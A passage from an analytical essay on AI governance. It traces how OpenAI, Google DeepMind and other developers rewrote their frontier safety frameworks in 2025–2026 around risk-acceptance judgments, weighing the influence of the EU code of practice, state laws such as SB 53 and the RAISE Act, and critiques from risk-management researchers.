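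So the tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to estimated risk. A company may use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk isn't one of the four that are always on the list. Most safety frameworks deal mainly with those four, so in practice a signatory needs capability triggers. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, which is the "then" half of an if-then commitment, and estimate when it will reach the next tier.

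Once it has set its tiers, the company must also explain how it will use them to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that approach is good enough. This is close to the two-step rule that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted by the end of 2025.

The two steps can be applied to the invented example from the first section, in which a model raised the chance that an attack succeeds from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and safeguards that stopped 95 percent of attempts to get its help left 0.01 extra successful attacks a year. Under the code, a company could define a tier by the rise to 0.3 percent. Once the model reached that tier, the company would list the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with its own criterion, for example 0.02 extra successful attacks a year. The company could also write a simpler rule that counts the risk as acceptable whenever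 a model at that tier has a given set of safeguards. If the company could justify this rule, it would seem to satisfy Measure 4.1 as well, and it is hardly different from the frameworks of 2023.

The experts put no limit on acceptable risk into the code. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, points out that companies set the limit themselves. It thinks the rule is valuable because a company that has written down its tiers and criteria in advance can't quietly become more tolerant when a launch approaches. How much this constrains a company depends on how precise the criteria are. "An appropriate level" would be much easier to reinterpret the week before a release than "no more than 0.02 extra attacks a year".

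### The safety margin and the decision to proceed

Signatories must also add a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that people find ways around the safeguards.

Suppose the company with a limit of 0.02 attacks a year worries about the last of these. Its safeguards let 5 percent of attempts through. If attackers learned to get 15 percent through, the remaining risk would triple from 0.01 to 0.03, which is above the limit. To leave a margin for this, the company would need safeguards that initially let through no more than about 3.3 percent, because 0.2 × 0.033 × 3 is roughly 0.02. But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so another company could choose a much smaller one.

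Anthropic's 2023 buffer had a similar purpose. The company tested for warning signs well before a model was likely to be dangerous. That buffer was a margin on capability, whereas the code's margin applies to the whole risk judgment, including the estimate of how well the safeguards work.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop a model, use it internally or sell it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assess it again. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable and describing the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report compares the risk with safeguards in place to what the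 model can do when testers bring out its full abilities, which is roughly the distinction between residual and inherent risk.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the EU code of practice. Its cyber tier begins when a model has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The CBRN tier covers models whose advice would significantly improve a non-expert's chances of making a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Each tier lists safeguards that the company must have in place before it develops or releases such a model. The company decides afterwards, in a separate step, whether the risk is acceptable.

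METR cautioned that the tiers were its own examples and that the safeguards might not be sufficient. Still, a framework built directly from the code resembles the early if-then commitments more closely than version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework does. The code can explain why a company would add a risk judgment, but not why it would make its triggers less specific.

### Who signed the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code, along with smaller firms, many of which have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as it said on 31 July 2025 it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Its partial signature makes little difference to safety frameworks, because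 the other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text of the code appeared, Meta announced that it would not sign, according to *AI Act*, a guide to the code by the law firm UGGC Avocats. NVIDIA, which also has a safety framework, is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration meanwhile accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

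The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

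No company rewrote its framework in 2025 under threat of an immediate fine. If the code influenced the wording, it was because companies were preparing for later enforcement or had signed the code and wanted their documents to match it.

### The code's phrases in Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind provides the best evidence that the code influenced developers. It published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the code's final text came out and seven weeks after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect. Google had signed the code by then.

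Some of the shared vocabulary comes from the Act itself. Google DeepMind opens version 3.0 by referring to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In 2024 the company wrote "powerful capabilities" there, and it still uses that phrase later in version 3.0. It also refers to "post-market monitoring", a term from EU product law that is odd in a document by AI researchers. It uses "systemic risk" only once, in the passage on annual reviews, and otherwise keeps its own term, "severe risk".

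Individual terms like these might have come from anywhere in the public debate. Longer phrases are harder to explain in that way.

| Subject | The EU code, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How safeguards might fail | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |
| Why an assessment might go out of date | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" | "capability improvements after the risk assessment" |
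| When to assess a model again | When the case for "why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" is "materially undermined" | When the case for "why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" is "materially undermined" |
| When to review the framework early | On "reasonable grounds to believe that the adequacy of their Framework" is in doubt | On "reasonable grounds to believe the adequacy of the Framework" is in doubt |

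Google DeepMind's framework also matches the code in structure. It describes risk assessment as identification, analysis, and "acceptance determination and mitigations", which is the code's sequence with the last two steps merged. Both texts allow a company to skip steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate. Both require a review at least once a year, first of whether the framework is adequate and then of whether the company has followed it.

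Two groups of authors are very unlikely to have arrived at all this independently. Whoever wrote these passages of version 3.0 evidently had the code, or a late draft of it, in front of them, though Google might have suggested some of the phrases during the drafting of the code.

Some of the matching passages concern risk acceptance. Version 3.0 summarizes "risk acceptance criteria", which Measure 4.1 of the code requires signatories to describe, and its factors for a safety case include the code's list of ways that safeguards can fail. The code meets the timing and wording tests as an explanation for this part of the shift.

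The code doesn't explain several parts of version 3.0. Google DeepMind had already made safety case reviews routine in February 2025. Two drafts of the code existed by then and may have influenced the company, but its term for the new procedure, "safety case", comes from safety engineering and doesn't appear in the code's measures on acceptance. The code also doesn't explain why the company redefined the CBRN and cyber triggers by "additional expected harm", since Measure 4.1 would have accepted the older triggers, which referred only to what a model enabled an attacker to do.

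Google DeepMind departed from the code elsewhere. Measure 4.2 applies to development as well as release, but under version 3.0 the company could keep developing a model that had reached a misuse trigger without first showing that its deployment safeguards were adequate. The code also requires tiers for four risks, including loss of control, for which Google DeepMind had only exploratory triggers and no acceptance criteria.

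The two texts also differ on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Google DeepMind's reasons for accepting a risk included which models other companies had released and how well protected those were. The code has one similar rule, which exempts a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade report, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

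Google DeepMind followed the code's language most closely on procedure, but departed from it on some of the questions that determine whether a model can be released.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta

If the code had been the main cause, the other signatories should have moved in the same direction and Meta should have lagged behind, but the evidence that this happened is poor.

OpenAI could have taken the idea of a risk judgment from the third draft of the code. It published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025, about a month after that draft and three months before the final code. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group on AI governance, noted that the draft "explicitly calls for risk tiering". In an earlier template, apparently based on the same draft, METR told companies to use test results, threat models, the scale and probability of harm, and a safety margin to judge whether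 a risk was unacceptable.

The wording gives little support for this. OpenAI's main terms in April were "Capabilities Report", "Safeguards Report" and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, none of which is the code's language. The term "residual risk" doesn't support it either, because it had already appeared in the Seoul commitments and the code's measures on acceptance don't use it.

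OpenAI also departed from the code on persuasion, which had been one of the four categories in its 2023 framework. Version 2 dropped the category and left the problem to other company policies, whereas the code treated manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI would probably not have removed the category that spring if it had been rewriting its framework to suit the EU. Google DeepMind added a trigger for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its own framework, after the final code had appeared.

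Anthropic signed the code, so it had the same incentive as Google. Yet its policy's version list shows no changes to its main framework between 14 May 2025 and 24 February 2026, seven months after the final code appeared. This is the strongest evidence against the simple explanation that signing led to new wording, though Anthropic might have met its EU duties elsewhere.

xAI comes closer to Google on timing. It dated its framework 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the duties took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But xAI had already used the title "Risk Management Framework" for a draft in February, before there was a final code to sign, so its preference for the language of risk probably had another origin.

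Meta began writing about catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios leading to them in February 2025, and later declined to sign the code of practice. Its choice of risk-based language therefore didn't depend on accepting the code. The comparison is imperfect because Meta is still subject to the EU AI Act and would have been reading the code's drafts. But if the company most opposed to the code was among the first to adopt this language, the code can't have been necessary for it.

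### California's SB 53

State law came later, and its approach to thresholds was closer to the old frameworks than to the new ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a week after Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

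The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds, which can have several tiers, for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how the developer applies safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews both the assessments and the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. As in the EU code, capability triggers are followed by a review.

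SB 53 is less demanding than the code because a developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The first item on the list, which METR quotes in a later edition of its template, concerns "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company could presumably meet much of this by pointing to what it already did for the EU.

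The law is specific about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition describes an outcome and doesn't mention any level of capability. SB 53 therefore combines both kinds of language, since it defines its subject by a harm and uses capability thresholds to detect it.

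There is no sign that SB 53 contributed anything of its own to Google's version 3.0. It could have influenced Google before it was signed, since the legislature had passed the bill earlier in September and its provisions on frameworks had been public since July. However, version 3.0 refers to "severe" risk, never to "catastrophic risk", and has no counterpart to the bill's figure of 50 deaths. Both the bill and version 3.0 cover models that a company uses internally, but so does the EU code, which Google DeepMind had demonstrably been reading.

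The case is weaker still for OpenAI's April text, because in spring 2025 SB 53 was a bill about whistleblowers and public computing resources. Companies knew that California might try again to regulate frontier models. Its previous attempt, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A company might have prepared for a similar law, but neither the text nor its date can confirm this, because a general expectation of regulation would not produce distinctive wording.

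### New York's RAISE Act and the "unreasonable risk" standard

Of the state bills of 2025, New York's RAISE Act came closest to requiring a risk judgment. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

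This rule had no capability trigger. A regulator would have looked at the model, its safeguards and the circumstances of the release, and asked whether the remaining danger was unreasonable, so a developer could have passed every test in its own framework and still have broken the law. Courts apply such standards in negligence cases, where they ask how likely a harm was, how bad it would have been and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

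Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text with provisions modelled on SB 53. They removed the standard and the prohibition on deployment, among other parts, leaving duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents.

The bill passed before Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework, so the company could have responded to it. But the phrase "unreasonable risk" doesn't appear in the framework. Its standard, "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", is closer to EU law, in which proportionality is a basic principle, and the code also lists proportionality among its principles. Illinois's SB 315, a measure on frontier AI, came after the 2025 rewrites, so it cannot explain them.

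The fate of the New York standard is some evidence that state legislators did not push companies from capability triggers to risk judgments. Two bills would have made a risk judgment legally decisive, but Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and New York dropped the provision from its bill before the bill took effect. The laws that the two states adopted leave companies free to use capability thresholds, and California's SB 53 requires companies to explain theirs.

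### Compliance documents outside the main frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have since responded to these laws with separate documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. In February 2026 it released version 3.0 of its main policy, which it calls "our voluntary framework", and said it would address elsewhere any legal requirements that differ from the policy or go further. A footnote gives SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as an example. In the policy, Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense, for the most extreme harms, and leaves the statutory meaning to its "separate compliance frameworks".

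OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It defines severe harm with the same figures as SB 53, which are far below those in OpenAI's main framework of April 2025. It also makes release depend on an acceptable residual risk, which is much closer to the EU code's standard than anything in the main framework. In July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety work lines up with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

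Comparing these two OpenAI documents is more useful than comparing companies, because OpenAI wrote both and only their purpose differs. When OpenAI wrote for regulators, it used their figures and their test of acceptability. Its main framework, written a year earlier, has neither. The law clearly can change how a developer writes about risk, which makes the absence of legal language from OpenAI's April 2025 framework more significant.

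Anthropic and OpenAI eventually put their legal material in separate documents, while Google appears to have used one public text both to explain its own policy and to meet its commitments under the code. This may explain why Google DeepMind's main framework contains the legal phrases and looks so different from the others. If so, the vocabulary of version 3.0 reflects how Google organizes its documents more than how it decides which risks to accept.

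The separate documents appeared months after the 2025 rewrites, so they don't prove that the companies were already keeping the two apart. The public texts may also be incomplete. Signatories of the code must give the AI Office their full framework, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore have adopted the code's acceptance criteria in full in an unpublished document.

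SB 53 may also have influenced the main frameworks without leaving shared wording as evidence. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked embarrassment, but California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish or face a civil penalty. A precise trigger is easier to break than a promise to reach an appropriate level of risk, so a company that expected such a law had a reason to write less precisely.

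## Criticism from risk-management researchers and borrowing between companies

Risk-management researchers objected that capability triggers don't show how much risk a developer is willing to accept. They had published this criticism by June 2024, and some of them later helped write the EU code. Developers were also reading each other's frameworks, and OpenAI credited Meta and Anthropic in the footnotes of its own.

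### Working backwards from a tolerable risk

In aviation, the regulator decides how much risk is tolerable. Engineers then use the permitted rate of catastrophic failures to calculate how reliable the controls and backup systems need to be.

AI developers started with the operating limits instead. They chose a capability level and matching safeguards, but didn't state how much risk would remain if they followed that rule. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. They classified even the "risk thresholds" in OpenAI's 2023 framework as capability thresholds.

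Koessler and colleagues recommended that a company first set a risk threshold, such as a maximum percentage-point increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use its model to cause a given amount of damage. The company would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold and the safeguards that would keep it below. Finally, it would rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

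Koessler and colleagues thought risk estimates were too unreliable for risk thresholds to replace capability triggers. They wanted companies to weigh the estimates alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design even when setting the triggers.

In February 2025, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues made this criticism more forcefully in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also scores developers' frameworks. They complained that the frameworks generally ignored the risk-management literature and departed from its norms "without clear justification". Their main concern was the lack of a stated risk tolerance, without which risk could keep rising as models improved and safeguards fell behind.

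Their alternative links the risk tolerance to two thresholds. The first is on a "key risk indicator", usually a measure of what the model can do. The second is on a "key control indicator", a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get around the model's refusals. Once a company has set any two of these three quantities, the third follows.

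A company can calculate a capability trigger from the risk it tolerates, as the invented example from the first section shows. Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt an attack, the company tolerates 0.02 extra successful attacks a year, and its safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to get the model's help. The risk without safeguards can then be at most 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4 extra successful attacks a year. Across 100 attempts, the model can therefore raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.4 percentage points, and this limit is the capability trigger. If the safeguards stopped 97.5 percent of attempts, the limit would be 0.8 points. Anyone who disagrees with the trigger can identify which input they dispute.

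In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scored 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, would need a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. If the company couldn't achieve that security, it would have to stop development until it could. This is still an if-then commitment, and a stricter one than most companies had made, but it includes a reason for setting the trigger at 60 percent.

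A common unit of risk would also let companies compare risks across domains. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that sets its cyber and biological triggers separately may accept far more risk in one domain than in the other without noticing. They also value criteria set in advance, which are harder to relax before a launch, as CSET does in discussing the EU code.

### Critics who wanted something else

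Only some critics of the frameworks wanted developers to start from risk. In January 2025, Pistillo reviewed the criticisms and sorted them into complaints that the frameworks were too vague, too narrow or too hard for outsiders to verify. For example, people could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Some researchers he cites wanted numerical risk limits to solve the problem of vagueness.

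Pistillo proposed measuring capabilities in finer detail. He wanted standards bodies to agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the components that make up a dangerous ability, and developers to use that list instead of their differing triggers. He also wanted developers to write safety cases and revise their frameworks as they learned more. His advice on measurement would have made developers rely more heavily on capability than before.

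An Oxford-led study came closer to the position of Koessler and Campos. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards, including the general standard for risk management and the one for medical devices. They found that the frameworks' thresholds "tend to be only implicitly connected to risk". For instance, a reader couldn't tell whether two levels with the same number in different domains meant the same combination of likelihood and severity. The researchers asked developers to make the connection to risk explicit and to justify their thresholds.

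They also thought standards bodies could learn from the frameworks. International standards are abstract, change only every few years, and mostly predate general-purpose AI. The standards rarely include the early warning tests that some developers use to decide when a model needs deeper study.

Some of these publications share authors. Campos and two colleagues from SaferAI, for example, helped write the Oxford comparison. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to how widely risk specialists shared the view, though the overlap doesn't weaken the papers' reasoning.

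Established practice also varies more than the aviation example suggests. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on American biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles. A laboratory can follow biosafety levels without estimating the yearly probability of an outbreak, so there is a respectable precedent for tiered rules without a stated risk tolerance.

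In some industries, operators must also make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator typically has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. AI companies that distrusted numerical limits could have borrowed this rule. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm sounds similar, but it lacks the cost test for deciding when the company can stop adding safeguards.

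### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Developers replied mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. In February 2025 the Forum accepted that risk thresholds were the most directly connected to harm, but considered them "currently challenging to implement". It cited the shortage of incident data, the chance that AI systems would fail in new ways, and the difficulty of modelling how the technology and society interact.

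The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) added that other industries mostly manage accidents, while AI developers worry more about deliberate misuse. Attackers study safety systems and look for ways around them, so past failure rates may reveal little about future ones.

The critics largely concede that estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues call this the main limitation of risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues admit in a footnote that linking capabilities to risks in numbers "remains challenging". In the example above, the capability limit would rise from 0.4 to 4 percentage points if 10 groups a year attempted an attack instead of 100, and fall to 0.04 if 1,000 did. A trigger derived from a risk tolerance can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, even if it looks more principled than one chosen by experts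 in a meeting.

Attempts to improve the estimates rely mostly on structured expert judgment. Campos and colleagues suggest the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panel might decide which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Developers could then test models on that task and treat a pass as a sign of that increase in real-world risk.

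Another approach is to break an attack into stages and have different assessors estimate how much the model helps at each one. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a biological attack with five stages: coming up with the idea, acquiring materials, producing more of the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. Because no assessor estimates the total, a company would find it harder to steer the answer towards the result it wants.

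Small errors at each stage can still compound. Suppose an attacker without the model has a 25 percent chance of passing each of the five stages, and so about a 0.1 percent chance of passing all of them. If the model raises the chance at each stage to 31 percent, as in the invented example, the total becomes about 0.3 percent. But few experts could reliably tell 31 percent from 36, and if the correct figure was 36 percent, the total would be about 0.6 percent and the uplift more than twice the estimate.

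OpenAI already tests models on the same five stages, but it measures whether a model gives useful information at each stage rather than estimating an attacker's chance of completing it.

Other researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists how to estimate likelihood and how to decide what risk to accept as unresolved questions.

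### Why poor estimates don't settle the argument

The developers' reply is a good reason not to let a risk estimate alone decide a release, but a weaker reason not to state a risk tolerance. A tolerance is a value judgment, so a company can set one without knowing how many attacks its model will cause. It could decide, for example, that it would accept no more than one extra catastrophic attack in a thousand years.

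Developers can answer that a limit is of little use, and may even do harm, if nobody can tell whether they have exceeded it. Koessler and colleagues themselves warn that a fixed limit gives a company more incentive to skew its estimate.

But the 2025 frameworks have the same problem. OpenAI's reviewers must decide whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If reviewers can't estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a stated limit, it is unclear how they can compare it with an unstated one. They can sometimes avoid this difficulty, such as when expert attackers fail to get anything useful from a protected model. In closer cases, the lack of a number mainly makes the decision harder for outsiders to challenge.

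The Forum also argued that companies shouldn't decide alone how much risk society accepts, and it wanted public debate involving a wide range of people. The critics agree, and both Koessler's and Campos's groups would prefer regulators to set the limit. They disagree with the Forum about what companies should do before regulators act. Campos and colleagues think developers should publish a tolerance in the meantime, because a company that chooses its safeguards and releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't written that level down.

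Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't settle how much risk AI developers should accept. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country, so a developer could cite a precedent for either figure.

### How the criticism reached developers

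The Forum's February paper cites Koessler and colleagues twice, which is direct evidence that the industry had read the critics. Their argument had therefore reached the association of most leading developers before OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April. The Forum's members by that summer included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Forum used the argument selectively. It agreed that capability is an indirect measure of risk and that companies should rely on capability thresholds for now. But Koessler and colleagues had also recommended that companies use a risk limit to help set those thresholds, and had encouraged companies to start experimenting with such limits immediately. The Forum put that off until "robust estimation methods are available".

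In June the Forum described a two-step rule as common practice. A model first reaches an "enabling capability threshold", a sign that it could contribute to extreme harm. The developer then uses an acceptable deployment threshold, or "residual risk threshold", to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had almost exactly this arrangement by the end of the year.

The June report is a weak explanation for the change because it appeared two months after OpenAI's rewrite and summarized what the Forum's members already did. For the second step, it quoted or described the rules of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but gave no wording from Google, although version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework already had safety-case reviews. Google DeepMind added its risk acceptance criteria three months after the report. The report may have encouraged it to catch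 up with its peers, but the EU code explains the addition better because its phrases match.

The code is also the clearest link between the critics and a developer's framework. Markus Anderljung, one of Koessler's two co-authors, and Marta Ziosi, the lead author of the Oxford comparison, were vice-chairs of working groups that drafted the code's safety rules. Pistillo thought the second draft, from December 2024, appeared to echo researchers' suggestions. Under that draft, companies were to describe how harm could occur and give best-effort estimates of when a risk might arise, for example as a probability distribution. Google DeepMind then used the final code's language in version 3.0 of its framework.

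What travelled along this route was mostly procedure, since the code left the limit itself to companies.

OpenAI may have heard the criticism more directly. SaferAI assessed OpenAI's first framework in 2024 and, according to Pistillo, recommended that developers consider the circumstances of deployment and "clarify scenarios". Version 2 does both by requiring staff to work out how a particular release could lead to severe harm. OpenAI wrote that "relevant publications from external researchers" had informed the update. It didn't name any, and many people could have suggested thinking about deployment, so this evidence shows that SaferAI had a chance to influence the update but only weakly suggests that it did.

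### What OpenAI took from Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI was more specific about what it borrowed from competitors. In version 2 of its framework, it set five conditions for tracking a risk as a main category. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (something people couldn't achieve before frontier AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed these criteria "in part".

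Ziosi and colleagues summarize Meta's criteria as requiring that a risk be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's list is nearly the same but adds "measurable," meaning that testers could build evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI thus took a list based on outcomes and added a condition that reintroduces capability tests.

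According to another footnote, OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in October 2024 and which still relied on capability triggers. OpenAI's staff therefore assess residual risk in a document whose closest acknowledged model comes from the older kind of framework. The format suits either kind of rule, because a developer can use a report on safeguards to check a list of requirements or to argue that the remaining risk is small.

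These footnotes are better evidence of borrowing than a resemblance between two texts, because OpenAI itself identified the connection. But they show only that Meta's criteria helped OpenAI choose which risks to track and that Anthropic's reports gave it a way to organize the evidence. Neither footnote covers the rule that requires a risk judgment, which is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm.

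### Timing, wording and comparison

Koessler and colleagues published early enough to have influenced every 2025 framework. Campos and colleagues' paper is unlikely to have influenced Google DeepMind's version 2.0, which appeared in the same month, but it preceded OpenAI's rewrite by two months, and SaferAI had made similar complaints in 2024. Pistillo's review came out only days or weeks before version 2.0. That version used safety cases, which Google DeepMind had already mentioned in 2024.

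The Oxford comparison appeared in October 2025, after both companies had finished their rewrites. It assessed Google DeepMind's version 2.0, so it didn't take account of the new triggers based on expected harm. It could have influenced version 3.1 in April 2026, in which the company gave residual risk its own stage. Ziosi and colleagues had asked developers to do much the same, but similar advice could be found in almost any risk-management textbook.

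The idea of a risk judgment is much older than any of these papers. Koessler and colleagues point to Google's 2018 AI principles, in which the company said it would proceed despite a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They call this a "very vague" risk threshold. Google therefore already had the idea of weighing risk, although the critics may have given it a more systematic vocabulary.

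The developers' wording gives little direct evidence that the critics influenced them. The developers did not adopt the critics' most distinctive terms, such as "key risk indicator" and "key control indicator", and the terms the two groups share, such as "residual risk" and "threat model", are common. OpenAI did adopt something close to a control indicator, since its staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and set an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. This requirement resembles Campos and colleagues' proposal more in structure than in vocabulary, but it is also an obvious one for any company that wants to know whether its safeguards work.

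Comparing companies doesn't help much in judging whether the criticism caused the shift, because the critics addressed all the leading developers at about the same time. Anthropic faced the same criticism as OpenAI but kept its triggers through 2025. xAI and NVIDIA both put "risk" in the titles of their frameworks, although neither was on the Forum's list of members with frameworks that June, so a company didn't have to be a member to adopt the language. Companies also copied from one another, as OpenAI did when it used Meta's criteria, which makes the comparison harder still.

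### The tolerance that developers left out

Developers adopted several of the critics' proposals by the end of 2025, but not the one that the critics considered most important.

| What the critics asked for | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated limit on likelihood and severity | Defines severe harm, but sets no limit on its likelihood | Acceptance criteria, but no limit |
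| Capability triggers derived from that limit | Triggers linked to "meaningful increases" in risk | CBRN and cyber triggers refer to expected harm, but give no amount |
| A measured target for safeguards | Yes, chosen for each safeguard | Tests and a safety case, but no general numerical target |
| A judgment on the risk that remains | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI came closer to the first two demands than the table suggests. It describes the risk associated with each capability threshold. For the High biological threshold, this is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups using known agents. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed this version and still found that developers generally lacked an explicit link between test results and real-world risk. OpenAI says the likelihood would rise significantly, but doesn't say from what level, or how much of the increase it would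 accept after adding safeguards.

Campos and colleagues' reasoning implies that OpenAI still has a risk tolerance. If a company fixes a capability level and how well its safeguards must work, the risk it accepts follows from those choices and the state of the world. In the invented example, a company that requires safeguards to stop 95 percent of attempts when the uplift is 0.2 percentage points accepts 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, even if it has never done the calculation. An outsider can't do this calculation from OpenAI's framework, because staff choose the safeguard targets separately for each release.

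The critics and the developers also considered risk at different stages. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to decide first how much risk was tolerable and use that mainly to set capability triggers. They thought companies could also consult risk estimates at release as a supplement. OpenAI kept triggers that it hadn't derived from a stated risk limit and made its main risk judgment after a model reached them. Google DeepMind went further by including expected harm in two of its triggers, but it didn't specify an amount, so these still can't be derived from a risk tolerance.

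The critics probably helped make risk assessment the expected form for a framework, especially through the EU code. Their influence does not explain the decision rule well, because the rule gives developers discretion that a stated risk tolerance would have limited. The critics also have a modest role in OpenAI's own account. OpenAI listed four changes that led it to rewrite its framework, and mentioned outside research and other companies' frameworks under the last. The first was that its models would soon be capable enough to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so it would need reliable safeguards.

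## Models that reached the biological and cyber triggers

In its rewritten framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It expected this to end because it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". Building safeguards would take more planning across the company than measuring capabilities had. In the accompanying announcement, it wrote that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place".

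By 1 August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a model with extra safeguards because it might have reached a biological trigger, though none of them had concluded that its model had done so.

### What happens once a model reaches a trigger

While all of a developer's models are below a capability trigger, the developer can release them without knowing how well their filters work or how many people would attempt an attack. In the calculation from the first section, an uplift close to zero keeps the added harm close to zero, whatever those other values are.

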